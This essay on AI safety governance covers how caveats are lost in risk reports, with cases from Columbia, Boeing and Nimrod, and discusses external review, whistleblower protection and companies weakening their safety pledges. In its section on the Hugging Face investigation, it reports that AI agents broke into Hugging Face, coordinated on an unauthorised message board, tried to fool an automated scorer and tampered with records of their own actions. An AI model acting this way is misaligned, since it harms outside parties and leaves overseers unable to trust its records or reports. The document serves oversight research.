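The best-documented example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) traces what happened during those 16 days to engineers' concerns about the foam strike.

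The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model based on tests with much smaller debris. One of their slides had the reassuring title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the model's prediction was close to a guess. A manager then gave the senior managers a short spoken summary. The investigators found that the senior managers concentrated on the conclusion that the damage did not endanger the flight and paid little attention to the uncertainty behind it.

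Engineers also tried three times to get images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. A senior manager could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the images and stopped the effort. The investigators concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally demanded proof that it was safe. One engineer wrote an email calling the decision wrong but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

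A related problem can arise when a company's own staff assess safety on a regulator's behalf, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to employees whom Boeing continued to pay. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

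The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

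Information also got lost inside the FAA. Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing's documents did not present MCAS as one complete function. Reviewers could therefore examine each part without seeing how dangerous MCAS was as a whole.

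These cases only partly apply to AI developers. Investigators look hardest at organisations that have had a disaster, so they learn little about similar organisations where doubts also faded and nothing went wrong. AI companies are smaller than NASA or Boeing, and some of their senior managers can understand a transcript. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, whereas the Columbia engineers were expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

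But there are signs that caveats were lost here too. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as reassuring, and disclosed only in correspondence with METR that a scan had failed on some training environments. Neither omission changed METR's conclusion, but they show that a caveat known to staff can be left out of the finished report, even at a company that invites reviewers to look for such omissions.

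The comparison with Boeing is too favorable to AI developers in one way. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, which could withhold approval, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no similar duty to a regulator. In most places no regulator has to approve a model before release, so even if an employee disclosed a bad result, it might not reach anyone with the power to stop the launch.

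### Is this groupthink?

People often blame such failures on groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in the 1970s. He argued that members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, and cited cases such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Tests of this plausible idea have given mixed results, and Aldag and Fuller's review of the research, *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), found little support for the theory as a whole.

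The leader's behaviour may matter more than how close-knit the group is. Flowers tested both in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977). Groups considered fewer facts and solutions when the leader pushed a view early, but close-knit groups did no worse than others. If this applies to AI developers, a chief executive should hear the safety staff's views before giving an opinion. Pressure to stand by an earlier public claim is a separate problem that can affect even a group that argues freely.

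### Separate internal reviewers

A company can ask employees who did not write an assessment to criticise it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team filled this role for the 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic, the team and METR both supported the report's conclusion about risk but questioned some of its evidence and reasoning.

An internal team can see almost everything without creating a new risk of leaks, and it knows where to look. But it has the same employer as the people it is checking, so it will probably share more of their errors than an outsider would. The July 2026 policy requires internal feedback but doesn't require a separate team to provide it. The feedback goes to the board and the Trust with the report, which is a good way to keep doubts from fading. This would work better if they received the comments on every draft, because authors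 can revise a report until an awkward comment no longer seems to apply.

The team also needs protection from the people it criticises. The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for AI systems that a company uses internally, with one team to monitor the systems and a board to oversee decisions to deploy them. This division would help only if the board could see the team's findings, including any the team had not resolved.

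### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work, and they normally report to the board instead of the managers they audit. Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that internal auditors could find weaknesses in risk management, give the board more accurate information and hear concerns from staff. He considers an internal audit function a promising addition but has no direct proof that it would reduce AI risk.

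The three developers already have some related checks. Anthropic reviews how it implements its policy and plans to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. OpenAI plans to assess its governance framework at least once every 12 months, and Google DeepMind assesses how well it has followed its own framework. A company could pass all of these checks even if it had misread a test result.

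Auditors could learn more by tracing claims back to their source. They might pick ten statements at random from a risk report, find the records behind each one, and list every caveat missing from the report. This would take much less expertise than repeating the tests, and would directly measure how much information the company's summaries leave out.

Independence is difficult here too. Many companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) found that these companies had less reliable accounts. An auditor who hopes to join the model team has a reason to avoid upsetting that team.

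### Written dissent

Another way to preserve a doubt is to let the person who holds it attach a written statement to the decision. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a written "non-concurrence". Managers have to respond, and both texts go with the document to the people who approve it. With a similar right, a NASA engineer might have sent the criticism that he held back.

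Some experiments support encouraging disagreement. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a decision in which members had to pool their information to identify the best option. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option before the discussion almost never found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when every member was initially wrong, largely because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Assigning someone to argue the other side seems less effective. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that real dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people playing the role.

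Before the group meets, a developer could ask each assessor to write down a probability and the best argument against release. Colleagues could not yet have influenced the answers, and facts that only one person knew would be on paper. The decision-maker would also see how confident each assessor was.

A procedure for written dissent can fail if staff are afraid to use it. Lawyers may also discourage it, since an attorney general could use a file of ignored warnings as evidence. If the company then asks staff to raise doubts only by phone, the record could be worse than it was before the procedure existed.

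### Sending raw results outside at the same time

All of these remedies leave the company in control of the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before an external reviewer sees it. The reviewer receives the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report. That would be an improvement, but reviewers would still start with a summary written by others.

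A developer could instead send test records to an outside reviewer automatically when managers get the first results. The reviewer could then form a view before hearing the company's conclusion, which should make the two less likely to make the same mistakes. The reviewer could also compare the final report with the original records and ask about missing caveats. Stix and colleagues suggest sharing information about capabilities, tests and safeguards with cleared employees and government agencies before internal deployment. Sending them the raw records as well would let them check the developer's summary.

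Sharing early results with an outside reviewer carries risks. These results are full of bugs, and the reviewer may mistake a broken test for a dangerous model. A copy kept outside the company also gives thieves another target. To reduce these risks, the reviewer could work on the developer's premises and agree to publish nothing until staff had explained the results. The records would still need to include debugging runs, so that staff couldn't choose which results to share.

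METR's embedded team at Anthropic may come closest to this, but six people with access to a large archive still need to know that a test took place. An automatic notice for each new test, with a link to its records, would let them find it before anyone decided what the result meant.

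## Can employees speak freely to outside reviewers?

Employees of AI developers can speak to outside reviewers only as far as their employer allows. California and the EU protect staff who take certain concerns to the authorities, but those protections mostly don't cover confidential conversations with a private reviewer such as METR. The issue became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

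### What staff can tell a reviewer

Staff can point a reviewer to tests that no report mentions. An engineer may remember a run that the team abandoned after a worrying result, or know that a colleague keeps a more complete log than the one in the official folder.

Staff can also reveal that they disagreed about what a result meant. If METR had spoken to the five Anthropic employees whose survey answers the company followed up on, it could have asked whether they had really misunderstood the question.

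Employees sometimes misremember, and some have grievances, so a reviewer should check what they say against the records where possible. But the records can be wrong too. In about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had tampered with the record of their own actions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let in three outsiders to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI first planned for two days on site, then invited them back twice. They finished on 16 August. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

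The investigators eventually saw about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had also removed its own researchers' access to that model.

Getting a representative set of transcripts took up most of the investigation. OpenAI started with about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then added about 200 more. To see how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages. Fifteen of these concerned the attack, and the transcripts included the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

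On the second visit, OpenAI had also explained that it chose those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that can miss agents that did something nobody thought to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly, for any agent that had used the main message board, and METR estimated that the new set covered a bit over 90% of the activity there. The investigators could measure the gap from the records, but they needed OpenAI's staff to explain what had caused it.

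OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it agreed beforehand that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

The public still learned a lot from the investigators. OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents used an improvised message board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had used it and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Media accounts had commonly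 described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test.

Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it gave the agents. METR didn't reprint them either, but it reported that they clearly allowed only one way of solving each task. METR found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

Some of the investigators' most interesting leads came from conversations with researchers. Several said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took instructions from one another. Both leads raised questions outside the agreed scope, so METR could mention them but not pursue them.

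### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Tomek Korbak, the technical contact, had wanted the investigators to see more. He said he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property.

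On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

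OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, around the start of October. Their accounts of what it told them differ:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
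- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt, but said that he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.
- **Wang** said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

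OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

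Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included working with METR, that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that the three had argued for more safety measures. The two sides disagree about whether any of them mishandled confidential information, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them if they had been less outspoken. Outsiders can't settle either point because OpenAI hasn't published its investigation's findings, and the messages that disappeared can't be used as evidence for either side. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had broken the same rules, but only the company can say.

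In a letter published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi). OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi argues that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal.

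Korbak later said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but the fear is plausible whichever account is right. Employees who read that OpenAI dismissed the person who served as its contact with METR over how he communicated, and who don't know what he did wrong, have good reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individuals by publishing the rules it says were clear. Employees can at least tell what is allowed with one group of evaluators, Apollo Research, because OpenAI's November agreement with it includes a list of approved staff.

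### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the report. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports.

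Whether employees are protected depends on who receives the report. SB 53 lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, and a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside reviewers METR, Apollo and Redwood aren't on the list. California's older whistleblower law protects all employees who report suspected violations of the law, but it too mainly covers reports to public bodies and people inside the company.

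A dismissed employee might therefore have a stronger claim based on what they told their manager than on what they told METR. If Korbak's internal warnings met SB 53's test, and he could show that they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could also order OpenAI to produce evidence that the public can't see. But a general argument about how to design models may not count as reporting a specific and substantial danger.

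The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report a breach through their company's internal channel or to a competent authority, such as the AI Office. It also protects some people who go public, for instance when an earlier report led to no proper action or the danger is imminent. Speaking privately to a reviewer normally doesn't qualify as any of these. The Directive may also offer little protection to someone who works in California.

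The Directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could give that role to a reviewer, and staff who reported a breach to the reviewer would then be using a protected channel. That protection wouldn't cover everything a reviewer wants to hear, because much of it, such as an engineer's opinion that the testers gave up too early, isn't about a breach of any law.

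Employees can also have financial reasons to stay quiet. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he gave up equity in the company so that he could criticise it later. SB 53 would limit contracts that stop safety staff from going to the attorney general, but it does not clearly give them the right to speak to an evaluator.

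### Making it safer to talk

The simplest arrangement is to name a contact for the reviewers. The contact learns what the reviewers need, knows whom to ask, and can correct a misunderstanding within minutes. But as Korbak's case shows, the contact is also at risk, because almost any conversation with the reviewers could later look like one that shouldn't have happened. A developer should give the contact a written mandate and appoint at least two people so that the work doesn't depend on one. The reviewers should also be free to tell the public if the company removes a contact during a review.

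Written rules help more if they list what staff may not share and allow the rest, as Anthropic's terms with METR roughly do.

The rules should also specify which messaging systems staff may use, how long to keep messages, and who can approve sharing a document. If OpenAI had required written approval for Balesni's proposal, the two sides could at least have checked whether he had it. Banning disappearing messages would be reasonable if staff had another private way to reach the reviewer. Without one, they would have to raise doubts about their managers on a system those managers can search.

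Interviews should take place without managers, and the reviewer should choose whom to interview. Volunteers, such as those METR sought at Anthropic in 2025, may be few, and they draw attention to themselves. A reviewer could instead pick names at random from everyone who worked on an evaluation. If four of 40 people knew about a problem, ten random interviews would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10% for a single interview. Managers would also learn nothing from seeing who attended.

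An employee can still be identified after a confidential interview. If only two people knew about a fault, publishing it may reveal the source. Under Apollo's agreement, asking OpenAI to attest to something an employee said could also reveal who said it. The reviewer should first look for the fact in the records, and ask the employee before taking it to the company. Outside investigations may also lack basic protections. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who examined Altman's conduct before he rejoined OpenAI's board in 2024.

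A reviewer can also ask the developer whether any employee has complained about the tests, the risk assessment or the decision to release, and what the company did about it. That way, employees don't have to approach the reviewer themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise certain concerns internally, so some records should exist. The reviewer should ask for the number of complaints and a summary of each, with names removed, because a yes or no wouldn't distinguish one mild objection from a dozen serious ones. A company whose staff are afraid to complain could truthfully answer "none", so reviewers should also ask the people they interview.

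## Do companies come under pressure to defend what they said before?

AI companies come under pressure to stand by earlier safety claims and promises, but in the known cases competition explains their actions at least as well as reluctance to admit mistakes does. In February 2026 Google relied on old tests for an upgraded model, OpenAI disputed what its own rules required, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. Later that year OpenAI gave one model its most serious risk rating and shelved another, so companies don't always play down danger. Psychologists have found that people sometimes defend a decision because they made it, though the best-known experiment has not replicated well.

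### Defending, reusing and redefining

Suppose a developer announces that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and an outside tester later gets the model to complete one. If the developer's staff dismiss a test they would have accepted before the announcement, they are defending the claim because they made it, which is a bias, since the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who made it.

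The developer might instead upgrade the model in June and reply that the March tests still apply. Reusing an old assessment is often sensible. For example, a developer doesn't need to repeat a month of biological tests after an update that only corrects the model's spelling. But reusing the assessment is a mistake if the upgrade could have changed the result.

The developer might also redefine a "serious" cyberattack so that the new result doesn't count. Companies wrote their early definitions with little experience, and some of those definitions needed to change. But a change is more suspicious if the developer made it after seeing the result.

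Outsiders can usually tell whether a company reused an assessment or changed a standard, because both leave a public trace. It is much harder to show that staff would have judged the same evidence differently if they had not made the earlier claim. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same evidence and making only one responsible for the earlier decision.

### Staw's failing investment

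*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether people put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves. Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company whose income was falling. Some of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra $10 million. The others read that another executive had already made the choice.

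Everyone then saw the next five years of results. For some students, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Each student divided another $20 million between the two.

When the first investment in a division had gone badly, students who had made that investment gave the division significantly more of the new money than students who had inherited the investment. When it had gone well, responsibility made no significant difference. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment. Both groups had the same figures, so the figures can't explain why they invested differently. Putting more money into a struggling division can still be a good decision, just as a company can be right to stand by a safety claim after one bad test.

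Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, put people in the same position as Staw's students who were responsible for a choice that turned out badly, and saw no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, analysed the choices of 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

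*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, also lists a mixed result from 2022. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), found partial support for Staw but failed to replicate a 2007 experiment on responsibility and regret.

In the original study, Staw asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish replication, partly because writing a justification could also affect what people remember. This difference may matter for AI companies, because a developer that publishes a system card has written a long justification under its own name. The failed replication is therefore weaker evidence about published safety claims than about private decisions.

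Having an audience may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, reports three preregistered studies in which people stuck with failing plans to protect their reputations and relationships. The effect faded when nobody was watching and they owed nobody anything. In other experiments, however, people persisted just as often in private. Responsibility for a decision probably makes some people cling to it, but the effect is too unreliable to assume that it applies to any particular company.

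### Answering for a claim before and after making it

The timing of a review may affect how honestly people think about their own work. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability. People tend to think more critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they are called to account after they have committed themselves, they tend to look for justifications.

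Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an earlier experiment with 325 participants that shows the effect of timing. Participants gave their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition fees. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and half did so afterwards. The researchers had the thoughts scored from 1 to 7 for complexity, with higher scores for people who weighed several sides of an issue and connected them.

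| | Anonymous | Expecting to face someone with unknown views |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts written before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| Thoughts written after taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 |

People who expected to justify their views to a stranger thought in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Taking a position anonymously did not simplify their thinking. People became defensive only when they had both taken a position and expected to justify it.

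The differences were half a point or less on a seven-point scale, and the subject was political opinion, where complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, the result suggests that developers should involve reviewers early. A safety team has committed itself to its conclusions by the time the system card comes out, and a reviewer who arrives then may mostly hear reasons why the card is right. If the team knows from the start that a reviewer will question its reasoning, it has a motive to look for the weak points itself.

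The reviewer should probably not share their opinions at first. When study participants had not yet taken a position and knew the views of the person they expected to meet, they moved towards those views. Safety staff who know which arguments a reviewer likes could do the same.

Threatening people may make them more defensive. In a 1979 experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, people playing managers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Staff who fear dismissal, or a lawsuit like California's, might react the same way.

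Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes an experiment in which auditors and salespeople, while still deciding, distorted information to favour whichever option was ahead. Making them accountable reduced the distortion somewhat, but only among the salespeople. *Do the Right Thing* found that, in a simulated meeting of advertising staff, accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. An early review is therefore worthwhile, but it can't guarantee a fair assessment.

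How people behave also depends on what they are held accountable for. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers consider how to hold intelligence analysts to account. Analysts judged on whether their forecasts come true may defend a bad forecast as basically right but too early, while those judged only on whether they followed a rigorous process may put their effort into appearing rigorous.

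### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role.

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000. The Haddon-Cave Review found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report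 Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The same summary describes the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the loss of XV230.

Thirty years of flying without a fatal fire is evidence that a fleet is safe, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year would still have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). AI developers have even less reason to rely on a good record, because each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

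The Nimrod safety case started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe, and its writers looked for evidence afterward. That belief came mostly from the aircraft's history, so Nimrod isn't a clear case of people defending their own earlier statements, but the effect was similar. A developer that has called its last five models safe could easily begin its sixth report the same way.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" and "audits of process only" among the faults of military safety cases. His Review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name might remind authors to look for danger, but it offers little protection. Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports, and METR still found that one of them relied on a survey that couldn't support its conclusion.

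### How much should a reader discount a safety claim?

A reader who suspects that a developer is defending an earlier claim can use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give its latest report. The reader starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make the claim if it were false.

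Suppose the reader begins with odds of 4 to 1 that a model's risk is low, which is an 80% chance. The developer then publishes a report that concludes "low risk". If the risk really is low, assume that the developer would write this with probability 0.95. If the risk is high, a developer anxious to protect its earlier claim might still write it with probability 0.6. The new odds are:

4 × 0.95 / 0.6 ≈ 6.3

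The chance that the risk is low has risen only from 80% to about 86%. Now suppose that the developer would wrongly write "low risk" with probability 0.2:

4 × 0.95 / 0.2 = 19

Odds of 19 to 1 are a 95% chance. Even if the two reports had the same wording, the reader should put the chance of high risk at 14% after the first and 5% after the second.

An admission that the risk is high is stronger evidence. The defensive developer would write one with probability 0.05 if the risk were low and 0.4 if it were high. The admission would shift the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of low risk to 2 to 1 against it (4 × 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.5).

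These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The second probability also depends on more than defensiveness, since weak tests can lead even an open-minded team to write "low risk" about a dangerous model. The calculation is for a reader who knows only the developer's conclusion, and someone who can check the transcripts can rely less on the author.

If a developer would reuse its old assessment for an upgraded model regardless of what the upgrade could do, readers learn nothing about the upgrade from that reuse, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

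### Google and the upgraded Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises and criticises them, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with a separate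 model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, but Google's replies don't confirm that.

Google's first reason is weak even if Deep Think did run on the old model. A mode that makes a model reason for longer can bring out abilities that the standard version doesn't show, and Google's promise covers an increase in performance, whatever caused it. But ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model had become more dangerous, and finding out required new tests.

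The second reply would answer the objection if Google published the tests. The reply also suggests that Google didn't think the old assessment was enough. Nothing in the case shows that staff were protecting their earlier conclusion, and they may just have wanted to launch quickly. Readers without the test results are just as badly informed whatever the motive was.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in the same month, began when OpenAI gave the model an unwelcome rating. As a precaution, the company treated it as its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself worked against its developers.

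OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only if a model could also work by itself over long periods. Gallagher recounts that two critics of the decision, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, because a model that soon loses track of its task is less likely to carry out a harmful plan. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so it couldn't show that the model fell outside the rule under its own interpretation. When a company can't determine whether a model qualifies for an exemption, the cautious choice is to apply the safeguards.

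This looks more like a dispute over the standard than a defence of an old claim. OpenAI accepted the bad news about the model's hacking ability and then argued about what it had to do as a result. Its interpretation would have been more convincing if the company had published it before having a model that needed the exemption.

xAI's exemption was harder to justify. In August 2025 it announced that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's reason was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with a model that carries out tasks than with one that only talks.

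### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

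Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence of this kind of pressure at an AI company, and he has no obvious reason to invent it. The pressure he describes came from staff knowing that one answer to a technical question could halt the company's work while its rivals carried on. It had little to do with pride in earlier statements. In terms of the Bayesian example, a strict promise could raise the probability of wrongly writing "low risk" from 0.2 towards 0.6.

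Dropping the promise might therefore make Anthropic's assessments more candid, but it also means that a candid assessment leads to less action. It is too early to say whether the assessments have become more candid. In August, under the new policy, Anthropic still took a more reassuring view than METR of its early warning threshold for AI research, though that may just have been an honest disagreement.

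Investor pressure may be a simpler explanation for the change. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. Gallagher, who quotes them, also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, less detailed document to satisfy California's SB 53. Anthropic's more detailed promises are in a policy that the law doesn't require it to follow.

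In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

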